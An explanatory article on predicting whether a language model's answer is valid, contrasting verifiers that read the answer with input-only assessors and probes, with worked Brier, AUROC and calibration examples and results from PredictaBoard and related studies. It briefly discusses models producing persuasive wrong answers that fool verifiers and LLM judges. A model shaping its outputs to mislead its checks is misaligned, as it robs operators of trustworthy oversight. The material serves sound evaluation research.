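# Checking a language model's answer versus predicting its validity from the input alone

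## How does checking an answer differ from predicting its validity from the question?

A verifier examines a large language model's answer after the model has written it, while an input-only predictor uses only the request, or the request together with the model's internal state after processing it. Both estimate the probability that the answer is correct, safe, or meets some other standard. These estimates are useful because an answer can be fluent but wrong, so users often can't judge it by reading it. Either estimate can help an operator decide whether to trust the model with a case, hand the case to a stronger model, or call in a person.

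Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that merges overlapping hotel bookings. Given one booking for 1 to 10 March and another for 8 to 12 March, the function should return a single block from 1 to 12 March. An input-only predictor scores the request before the model runs. It was trained on the same model's results on several thousand earlier coding requests. About six in ten of the programs written for similar requests worked, so it gives this one a score of 0.6. The operator refuses requests that score under 0.5, so this one goes through, and the model writes twelve lines of code.

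Once the model has written the code, a verifier can check it. The simplest verifier is a set of unit tests, small checks that run the code on inputs with known results. The code passes the ordinary cases but fails a test with one booking for 1 to 10 March and another for 2 to 3 March. It returns a block that ends on 3 March, because it overwrites the first end date instead of keeping the later one. The verifier's estimate drops to nearly zero. If the model had written that line correctly, the tests would have passed and the estimate would have been close to one. The predictor's estimate would have been 0.6 in either case. The bug in this particular program doesn't make 0.6 a mistake, because that number describes how often the model succeeds on requests of this kind.

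### The two estimates

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give both quantities a common notation. Without the answer, the estimate is

p̂(V | i, s, u)

and with the answer in hand it is

p̂(V | i, o, s, u).

The symbols mean the following.

- V is validity: whether the outcome meets the standard that matters in the case at hand, such as correctness or safety. It is often 1 or 0, but it can be a graded score.
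- i is the instance, meaning one particular request. Adding two numbers is a task; "712+123=" is an instance of it.
- s is the system under judgement, here the subject model.
- u is the user. The same output can be valid for one person and not for another, though most experiments on language models leave this term out.
- o is the output, here the twelve lines of code.

The vertical bar reads "given". The hat on the p marks an estimate, as distinct from the true probability p, which nobody observes directly.

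Zhou and colleagues call a predictor reactive if it uses the model's output o and anticipative if it does not. Content filters and verifiers are reactive. A reactive predictor can make its estimate only after the model produces an output, so it needs a pause before that output takes effect. A chatbot allows such a pause because the operator can hold back its reply. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, may not. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat anticipation as necessary when someone wants to know, before an agent starts, whether it will do something undesirable while carrying out a command. When there is a pause, they consider it easier to decide using the output, especially for safety, although cost, privacy or the nature of the system may rule this out.

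Neither estimate requires predicting the output itself. Zhou and colleagues separate the base problem, which the subject model has to solve (merge the bookings), from what they call the alt problem (will this model succeed at merging the bookings?). In their running example, passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether it will arrive safely. They cannot predict every turn of the wheel and don't need to. Similarly, a predictor that cannot write the booking function might still give a good estimate if its training data show that the subject model tends to make mistakes with nested date ranges.

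### Where the distinction comes from

Two papers from the summer of 2022 did much to shape the current distinction. In one of them, *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) objected that benchmarks reduce thousands of individual results to an average, which no longer shows how a system will behave on a new problem. They proposed training a second model, called an "assessor", on the individual results. The assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability of a result r for a system with profile π in a situation μ. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. A later paper in the same research programme, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), describes assessors as external models that predict success from features of the task instance, without running the system being assessed.

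In the other paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had the model itself estimate two probabilities. For P(True), they showed the model a question and an answer it had produced earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly if asked, estimated without a proposed answer.

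To obtain P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output, a "value head", to the model and trained both together on whether the model's own answers were correct. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "knows" and 10 labelled "does not know", which pushed the prediction towards two thirds. They then took the score at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer.

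"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also notes that the two probabilities are about different things. P(True) concerns the world, specifically whether a statement is correct, while P(IK) concerns whether this particular model can answer the question. The paper qualifies this interpretation of P(IK), because a predictor could score well merely by learning which questions are hard for everyone.

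Work on statistical uncertainty makes a similar distinction. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) uses "uncertainty", U(x), for a property of the input x and the spread of predictions it leads to, and "confidence", C(x, y), for a judgement on one prediction y. In a bell curve, the variance measures uncertainty and is the same whichever value comes up, while a value's distance from the middle measures confidence in that value. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same convention across the literature. However, *Generating with Confidence* cites earlier studies that used U(x) to predict whether a particular response was correct, and its own experiments found confidence more reliable for this. Similarly, in the booking example, 0.6 is a reasonable number for the request but a poor one for the program with the bug.

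### What counts as ignoring the output

Many methods lie somewhere between a glance at the request and a full check of the answer. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, sort them by how much of the answer they observe. They write the ideal score as

u*(I) = E[U | I],

where U is the unreliability of the response (0 if it is fully correct, 1 if it is wrong), I is the information available, and E stands for the expected value. If answers are simply right or wrong, u* is the probability of an error. An input-only predictor and a verifier therefore aim at the same formula and differ in what I contains.

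| What the estimator reads | Example | How much of the answer must exist | Input-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request text only | External assessor | None, and the subject model need not run | Yes |
| Activations on the prompt | Pre-answer probe | None, but the subject model must process the prompt | Yes |
| First tokens of an answer | Uncertainty score with early stopping | The opening | No |
| Token probabilities of an answer | Entropy averaged over the answer | One whole answer | No |
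| Agreement among several answers | Semantic entropy | Several whole answers | No |
| The full answer | Unit tests, P(True), a second language model | One whole answer | No |

Predicting validity from the question uses only what can be computed before the model generates the first token of its reply, all of which is a function of the prompt. A score that uses any generated token is partly a score of the answer, because each token records which continuation the model produced.

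Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as text passes through them. A pre-answer probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers after the last token of the prompt. It counts as input-only because no answer exists yet, even though the subject model has already processed the prompt. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) wrap the user's question in a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer accurately, yes or no. They compute the probability of "yes" from a single pass over that prompt, then combine such probabilities across layers and token positions. Although this method uses the probability of a word the model could output, it is also input-only, because the model generates nothing and the "yes" would answer a different question from the user's.

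Early stopping counts as checking an answer because it uses the model's output, though it may need only part of an answer. Zhu and colleagues let the model begin its answer and turn each token's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, into an uncertainty score. They keep the highest-scoring tokens seen so far and stop the model once that set has gone unchanged for a fixed number of steps. Methods that use the working many models write before their final reply also count as checking, because the model generates those tokens too.

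Methods that measure agreement among several answers are harder to classify. In semantic entropy, one such method, a program samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The result is a property of the question, U(x), but the program has to read whole outputs to compute it. Zhu and colleagues note that such a score rates the set and does not show whether any single answer is reliable enough to use. If the model wrote five booking functions and only four handled nested bookings properly, all five, including the faulty one, would share the same score. The survey of uncertainty and calibration describes other methods that give each answer its own confidence score by measuring how similar it is to the rest. Both kinds of method use outputs, so neither is input-only.

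An input-only predictor is restricted to the input when it makes a prediction, but not during training. Nearly every such predictor learns from the subject model's past answers. Zhu and colleagues even train one on uncertainty scores taken from partly generated answers, after which it needs only the prompt. The input is everything in the model's context at the time of prediction, including any documents and, in a conversation, the model's own earlier replies. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the model had still not answered.

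A benchmark called PredictaBoard turns this line into a rule of entry. It ranks pairs, each made up of a language model and a predictor of that model's failures. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, bar predictors that rely on the subject model's outputs and admit those that use its activations on the input. They give three reasons:

- A method that uses outputs may come to lean implicitly on the correct answers, which nobody has in real use. Leaving outputs out altogether removes the risk.
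- The subject model cannot manipulate a predictor through text that the predictor never receives. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this with training on human approval, which has made models' outputs more persuasive.
- The operator saves the computation that would go into answers that were predictably going to fail, a saving that is complete only if the predictor does not need to run the subject model at all.

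The benchmark's starter predictors use only the text of the request, which is stricter than the rule requires. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the framework could easily include verifiers, so excluding them is a choice about what to study rather than a limit of the scoring.

### How to score a predictor

Both families produce probabilities, so the same measures apply to both. Each measure compares the probability with the ground truth, the reference label for whether the answer was valid. Suppose a subject model has handled five coding requests, three of them correctly. One predictor gives each request its own score, while another always gives the model's average accuracy, 0.6.

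| Request | Answer valid? | Informed predictor | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Parse a spreadsheet export | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Merge overlapping bookings | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Convert between time zones | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Schedule forty shift workers | No | 0.1 | 0.6 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case has a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Three valid and two invalid cases make six pairs. The informed predictor orders five of them correctly, and its only error is ranking the time-zone request below the bookings, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The constant predictor ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

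The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. The informed predictor scores (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.134. The constant predictor scores 0.24, and in general a predictor that always states the average accuracy q scores q(1 − q).

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases scored near 0.7, for example, about 70% should turn out valid. To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the cases by score, splits them into groups, and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its success rate, weighted by group size. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, but the five cases here allow at most two. The informed predictor's top three scores average 0.77 against a success rate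 of 0.67, and its bottom two average 0.30 against 0.50, which gives an ECE of 0.14. The constant predictor has one group, whose mean score and success rate are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero.

So the constant predictor scores best on calibration alone, but it is useless because the operator cannot use it to decide which of the five requests to refuse. The Brier score can also hide this problem. For a subject model that is right 95% of the time, the constant predictor achieves a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained P(IK) only on trivia questions and tested it on other tasks. Its Brier scores on arithmetic and on grade-school word problems were almost equal, at 0.194 and 0.200, but its AUROC was 0.928 on the arithmetic and 0.624 on the word problems. The model failed most of the word problems, so uniformly low scores were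 enough for a respectable Brier score.

PredictaBoard deals with this by also reporting Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score on which the constant predictor always gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The informed predictor in the table gets 0.48. Most of the benchmark's starter pairs scored close to 0.

AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. If we halve every score of the informed predictor, the order does not change, so AUROC remains 0.83. But the predictor now gives the string reversal a 45% chance and the bookings 30%, its Brier score worsens to 0.26, and an operator who refuses everything under 0.5 would refuse all five requests. Ranking is enough for an operator who wants to send the riskiest tenth of requests to a human, but one who has promised to keep errors below a fixed rate also needs reliable probabilities, or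 at least a threshold set on fresh data.

The accuracy-rejection curve is more closely related to that decision, because it shows how the subject model's accuracy changes as the operator rejects more of the lowest-scoring requests. With the informed predictor, accuracy starts at 60% and rises to 75% after one rejection. It falls to 67% after the second, because the model answered the rejected time-zone request correctly, and reaches 100% after the third. With the constant predictor, the operator can only accept everything or reject everything. Pacchiardi and colleagues use this curve to find the largest share of requests that an operator can accept while keeping errors within a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the operator can accept two of the five requests with the informed predictor and none with the constant predictor.

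The curve is designed to depend on the subject model as much as on the predictor. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so evaluating the predictor alone would favour bad models. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two imaginary systems. One is right 66% of the time and has a predictor with a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better). The other is right only half the time, but its predictor scores 0.029. The less accurate system does better at error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10% because its operator can better tell which answers to trust.

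Comparing an input-only predictor with a verifier also requires testing both against the same individual answers. Otherwise, the gap between their AUROCs does not show what reading the answer adds. When Kadavath and colleagues compute AUROC for P(IK), they count a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers to it were correct. For P(True), each answer has its own label. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 therefore counts as known for P(IK), although a verifier would have to catch the 10 wrong answers. Because the labels differ, the P(IK) AUROC of 0.864 for trivia cannot be compared directly with an AUROC for P(True).

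## How much can be known before the model answers?

If a model answers a question correctly 20 times out of 30, no single label assigned in advance, "correct" or "incorrect", fits every run. The results vary because language models usually sample their output. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. In the booking example, one run might keep the later end date and the next might overwrite it.

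In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B solved 51.81% of a set of easy and medium geometry problems with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When the model sampled 16 answers per problem, at least one was correct on 89.90% of the problems. The samples included a correct answer for 79% of the 186 problems that greedy decoding failed on. So for most of those failures, the same prompt could produce either a correct or an incorrect answer.

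Before the answer exists, then, the best thing to predict is the model's success rate on that prompt. If x is the prompt and V = 1 means a valid answer, the success rate is

p(x) = P(V = 1 | x).

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines this quantity as a verifier's average verdict over the model's answers to x, and estimates such rates from 256 answers per problem. The value depends on the model and its settings as well as the prompt. For example, it can change with the temperature, which controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token.

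### The lowest error an input-only predictor can reach

Suppose a predictor states probability q for a prompt whose true success rate is p. The answer is valid with probability p, and the squared error is then (1 − q)². Otherwise the squared error is q². The expected Brier score on this prompt is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The predictor can only affect the last term, which is zero when q = p. Averaged over all prompts, its expected Brier score therefore cannot fall below

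E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

A prompt adds nothing to this floor if the model always succeeds on it or always fails. It adds the most, 0.25, if the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this probability still has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

The floor is the same for an external assessor and a pre-answer probe. A probe may estimate p(x) much better, but the activations it reads contain no information about random draws that haven't happened yet.

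How high the floor is in practice depends on how success rates vary across prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures this with the law of total variance. If p̄ is the model's average accuracy,

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

Always guessing the model's average success rate, p̄, gives a Brier score of p̄(1 − p̄). By learning which prompts are hard, an input-only predictor can lower that score by at most the variance of p(x), the model's success rate on prompt x. The remainder is the lowest score such a predictor can reach. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p̄, 1 − p̄) distribution, fits the spread of success rates across questions well. Under that distribution, the lowest reachable score is exactly half of p̄(1 − p̄). For a model that is right 60% of the time, a perfect input-only predictor would cut the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.12.

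This is only a rough guide, because the split between variation across runs and variation across questions changes with the settings. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between runs was larger than variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, although the total stayed similar. Stronger models also had more success rates near 0 or 1, which lowers the minimum prediction error relative to that of a constant guess. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the minimum error for predicting safety could be quite different.

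### What reading the answer adds

With the output o in hand, the best possible estimate is r(x, o) = P(V = 1 | x, o). By the same argument as before, the floor is now E[r(1 − r)]. The average of r over all the answers a model might give to a prompt is p(x), so subtracting one floor from the other gives

E[p(1 − p)] − E[r(1 − r)] = E[r²] − E[p²] = E[Var(P(V = 1 | x, o) | x)].

The ideal gain from reading the output is therefore the amount by which the best estimate varies between answers to the same prompt. If all answers to a prompt look equally likely to be right, reading them adds nothing. If the output determines whether the answer is valid, r is always 0 or 1, and reading the output removes all of the input-only error. The output doesn't always determine this, since Zhou and colleagues point out that people judging validity can reach different verdicts on the same behaviour.

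Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a general version of this result, which covers the Brier score and every other scoring rule that rewards stating the true probability. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) contains an earlier version for the Brier score. Applied to a real input-only predictor, the general result splits its Brier score into four parts:

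- Miscalibration, which an operator can reduce by adjusting the scores on fresh data.
- Grouping loss, where prompts with different success rates receive the same score. Adjusting the scores cannot fix this, because the predictor has already merged the prompts, so the operator needs a better predictor.
- The gain derived above, which is available only to something that reads the answer.
- Whatever remains uncertain after the best possible reading of the answer.

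### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's prompts are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. Its average accuracy is 60%. Always predicting 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A perfect input-only predictor outputs 0.9 for easy prompts and 0.3 for hard ones, which gives a score of (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15.

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the prompt, then out of 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, it accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones. So 54 of the 62 accepted answers (87%) are right, compared with 6 of the 38 rejected ones (16%). An estimator that uses only the verdict, assigning a probability of 0.87 to accepted answers and 0.16 to rejected ones, has a Brier score of 0.12.

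An estimator that uses both the prompt and the verdict can state four different probabilities.

| Prompt | Chance the answer is right if accepted | Chance the answer is right if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% success) | 98% | 53% |
| Hard (30% success) | 66% | 5% |

Its Brier score is 0.091, better than either source of information achieves alone. The same holds for AUROC.

| Estimator | Brier score | AUROC |
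|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Perfect input-only predictor | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Verifier, ignoring prompt difficulty | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Both combined | 0.091 | 0.93 |

The two signals complement each other because the same verdict means different things on different prompts. A rejected answer to an easy prompt is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because the model makes so few mistakes on easy prompts that many rejections are false alarms. The estimator that ignores difficulty gives such an answer a 16% chance of being right. On easy prompts, this estimator does slightly worse than the input-only predictor, with a Brier score of 0.094 against 0.090. Reading the answer helps most on hard prompts. If an estimator already accounts for difficulty, adding the verdict lowers its Brier score by 0.089 on hard prompts and 0.028 on easy ones.

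The example in one respect overstates the benefit of combining a verifier with an input-only predictor, because its verifier's scores, unlike those of real verifiers, don't reflect how hard the prompt is. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found a correlation of 0.59 between a task's average verifier score and how often the model solved it. The AUROC was 0.79 when Iyengar pooled all the tasks but 0.75 among answers to the same task. Part of such a verifier's apparent skill therefore comes from recognising easy tasks, which an input-only predictor might do without seeing an answer. If so, combining the two would help less than it does in the example.

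### Choosing among several answers

An input-only score is the same for every answer to a prompt, so using it to pick the best of eight booking functions generated from the same prompt amounts to choosing at random. Among answers to a single prompt, even a perfect input-only predictor has an AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of success on a prompt and produces eight independent answers. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so a selector that always recognises a right answer succeeds about 94% of the time. An input-only score is the same for all eight answers, so an operator who has only that score to choose by still succeeds 30% of the time.

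*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that generating more answers can make a good one ever more likely to appear without making it any easier to recognise. Choosing the good answer requires further evidence about the candidates, such as the result of running the code or checking a proof.

An imperfect verifier supplies some of that evidence. Iyengar derives the success rate of a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and counts as failing if the verifier accepts none:

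(a / s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here N is the number of answers, s is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, and a is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted. For the verifier in the worked example on a hard prompt, a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and s = 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. With eight answers the success rate is 65%, far above 30% but well short of 94%. More answers would barely help, since the rate can never exceed a / s. This is the chance that an accepted answer to a hard prompt is right, which the table above gives as 66%.

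In the geometry experiments, too, selection achieved only part of the gain possible from the sampled answers. On two sets of hard problems, a selection method closed 29% and 13% of the gap between majority voting and a perfect selector.

An input-only score can still help the operator decide which prompts to sample repeatedly. The 94% figure applies to a prompt with a success rate of 30%, and a model with an average success rate of 30% may have few such prompts. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an average success rate of 27% on problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A good input-only predictor could identify those problems before the operator runs ten attempts at each. The operator could also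 use it to compare models, since each model has its own success rate on the prompt.

### When the model always gives the same answer

An operator can remove the randomness by using greedy decoding or by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The output is then a function of the input, including any seed. If the output also determines validity, p(x) is 0 or 1 for every prompt, so the input-only floor is zero. The theoretical gain from reading the answer is also zero, because the input and the model already determine what the answer will be.

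In practice the booking request is no easier to judge. Anyone with the prompt, the model and enough computing power could find out whether the code will work by running the model and testing the result, but an input-only predictor is meant to avoid that work. The two approaches now differ in how much computation they use, rather than in the information available to them.

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach within given limits on data, time and computing power. Without those limits, the unpredictability of a deterministic system could approach zero, but they add that finding a perfect predictor would usually be intractable.

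*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers an encrypted message whose public key everyone knows. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the text, so in classical information theory the encrypted message is as informative as the original. For any real reader, it is close to useless until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues say that computation can therefore create "usable information". Running a language model similarly turns what is implicit in the prompt into code that a verifier can test.

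A deterministic process can look exactly like a random one to an observer with limited computing resources. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of strong pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a short seed into a long string of digits. Without the seed, no efficient program can distinguish these digits from truly random ones.

The same thing happens to a limited input-only predictor. Suppose it can identify booking requests but not which of them will lead the model to overwrite an end date. If 30% of booking requests succeed, its best prediction is 0.3 for each, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. The score would be the same if success were random, with a 30% chance on each request. A better predictor could lower the score in the deterministic case but not in the random one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the related point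 that "irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information available to the predictor.

Turning off sampling doesn't remove every source of chance. Zhou and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has an accident because another car swerves. A software agent has the same problem if a web page changes after the agent starts work. Wang calls fixing the seed or lowering the temperature a brittle way to reduce noise, because it works only for exactly the same model.

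### When extra information misleads

Reading the answer never worsens an ideal predictor's expected score, because the gain is an average of variances, which cannot be negative. The predictor can always ignore the answer and output p(x). Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for predictors with limited computing power, using a different score, the log loss. They require the set of available predictors to include ones that ignore the extra information, a condition they call "optional ignorance".

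That result applies to the best predictor in the set, but an engineer has to find that predictor from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues warn that a complex set of predictors can overfit, meaning that training produces a predictor that relies on coincidences in the training data. A long answer offers many more such coincidences than a short prompt. For example, a verifier might learn that answers with a certain layout are usually right because they happened to be right in the training examples.

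Even a predictor that has learned the right probabilities can become inaccurate if the model's answers change. On the hard prompts from the worked example, the estimator that uses both signals gives an accepted answer a 66% chance of being right and a rejected answer a 5% chance. If the model's wrong answers became more persuasive, so that the verifier accepted 80% of them instead of 20%, only 33% of accepted answers would be right, but the estimator would still output 66%. Its Brier score on these prompts would rise to 0.30, worse than the 0.21 of an input-only predictor that always outputs 0.3, so the operator would do better not to read the answers. An ideal predictor adjusted for the change would score 0.207, slightly better than the input-only predictor because it also uses the verdict.

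Persuasive wrong answers are common enough to be a practical concern. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

### Training for each estimate

Since the ideal estimate changes once the answer exists, a model that states its confidence at both points needs two training targets. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state one probability before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. They define the two as

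p_question = P(c = 1 | x) and p_answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ),

where c is 1 if the answer is correct, z is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer, and ŷ is that answer.

During training, the model produces N complete responses to each prompt, and an automatic check marks each one correct or incorrect. The target for the probability given before answering is the share of the N responses that are correct. The target for the probability given after answering is the result for that one response. If five of eight responses are correct, the target before answering is 0.625 for all eight, and the target after answering is 1 for the five correct ones and 0 for the other three.

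For each probability it states, the model gets a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the target. Finlay and colleagues also reward correct answers, because otherwise the model could get a high reward by answering wrongly and stating low confidence.

The shared target made training harder. The method compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt. If the model states nearly the same probability at the start of all eight responses, their rewards for that probability hardly differ, and the model learns little from them. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the first probability soon collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore began by training the first probability alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter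 model.

Using the wrong target does more damage after the answer than before it. Before the answer, single outcomes are a noisy target, but expected squared error is lowest at p(x) whether the target is a single outcome or an average over several responses. Kadavath and colleagues relied on this when they trained P(IK) on separate "knows" and "does not know" labels. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. With eight responses and a true success rate of 0.3, the average is typically off by about 0.16.

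If the average were the target after the answer, the three incorrect responses would have the same target as the five correct ones, 0.625, so training would push the model to ignore the differences between its answers. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the final confidence was less well calibrated on all three sets of questions from outside the training distribution.

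## How well do outside predictors anticipate a model's failures?

An external assessor does not run the subject model, so it has less information than any other predictor. In published tests, such assessors have scored anywhere from chance to an AUROC above 0.9. The choice of test questions explains much of that range.

### How to build an external assessor

The operator in the booking example would first have the model write programs for several thousand coding requests, use unit tests to mark each program 1 or 0, and store every request with its mark. The operator would then split the records into three parts, for training the assessor, choosing a threshold and final testing. Nearly identical requests have to go into the same part, because otherwise the assessor can score well by remembering them.

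Next, a program turns each request into a fixed list of numbers, called its features. Researchers have mainly used three kinds:

- A text embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a separate model computes from the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nobody has to know anything about the task to use one, but it may reflect a request's topic more than its difficulty.
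- Task descriptors are simple facts that a program can read off the request, such as its length or whether it contains a date. They are cheap, but a person has to choose them for each kind of task.
- Rated demands state how much of some ability, such as logical reasoning, the request calls for. A person or a language model assigns the ratings from a written scale.

The operator then fits a classifier to the features and marks. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, computes

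p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where x₁ to xₙ are the features. Training chooses b and the weights w₁ to wₙ so that the estimates fit the marks as closely as possible. A random forest instead averages many decision trees, each of which sorts requests by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. It can learn combinations, for example that date ranges cause trouble only when one lies inside another.

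The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth g, a wrong one costs c and refusing costs nothing, then running the request pays when p̂g > (1 − p̂)c, or

p̂ > c / (c + g).

If a faulty booking program does nine times as much harm as a working one does good, the threshold is 0.9. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, the operator can instead use the second part of the data to lower the threshold step by step until the error rate among accepted requests reaches the limit.

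The last step is a test on the third part, which has to be large enough to estimate the error rate precisely. Five errors among 100 accepted requests suggest an error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The operator also needs a test on requests from a different source, since users may start asking for things that the training data didn't cover.

### An early success with spreadsheet data

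In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built an assessor for data wrangling, which means converting untidy spreadsheet entries into one format. A typical problem is to convert a date such as "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)" to Central European time in a standard layout. The results came from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 Google models, with zero to ten worked examples in each prompt.

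The team used a program to compute 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contains a dot or starts with a digit. A prompt with two worked examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), which gives 270 features. The team used one random forest of 100 trees for all 26 models and included each model's size and family as features.

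For comparison, Zhou and colleagues took the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output. That number exists only once the model has answered.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Accuracy | Brier, assessor | Brier, own output | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 52% | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.901 | 0.908 |
| 1.3 billion | 58% | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| 6.7 billion | 63% | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
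| 175 billion | 69% | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.917 | 0.944 |

The assessor was slightly worse at every size. Over all four sizes combined, its Brier score was 0.025 higher, and 0.019 of that difference came from miscalibration, the easiest part to correct.

The team also tried a cautious rule that rejected any request with an estimated chance of success under 1%. It rejected 5,340 requests, or 22% of the GPT-3 test set. These included 46% of all the failures and only 1.6% of the correct answers, so accuracy rose from 55% on the full set to 69% on the remaining requests. But 226 of the rejected requests, or 4.2%, would have succeeded, which is several times the rate a 1% threshold should allow.

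These AUROCs are partly due to the test's mix of prompts with different numbers of worked examples. The largest GPT-3 had earlier solved 56% of such problems with one example and almost 90% with ten. An assessor that could only count the examples in a prompt would therefore have had some success at ranking.

### PredictaBoard's harder test

The requests in PredictaBoard, the benchmark that ranks pairs of models and predictors, look much more alike. They come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of 11,383 questions in subjects from law to physics. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on one part of the exam to predict how each of 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, would do on another part.

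They represented the questions in four ways, using OpenAI embeddings, two older kinds of word embedding, and counts of short word sequences. On each representation they trained three assessors, two using versions of logistic regression and one using XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all.

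Most pairs did slightly better or slightly worse than chance. Only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15 (a constant guess gets 0). XGBoost had the worst Winkler's scores, a sign of poor calibration. Small language models fine-tuned to predict success were no better than the simpler assessors.

The team then measured what share of requests an operator could accept while maintaining a required accuracy. At 80%, the best pairs did well because the most accurate model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The share fell drastically at 90% and 95%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair.

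Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, its assessor has an AUROC of 0.7, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The operator can accept 82% of requests at a required accuracy of 80%, but only 24% at 90% and 3% at 95%. The fall is so steep because reaching 80% means removing about a quarter of the errors, while reaching 95% means removing more than four fifths of them, and by then an assessor this weak has also rejected nearly all the right answers.

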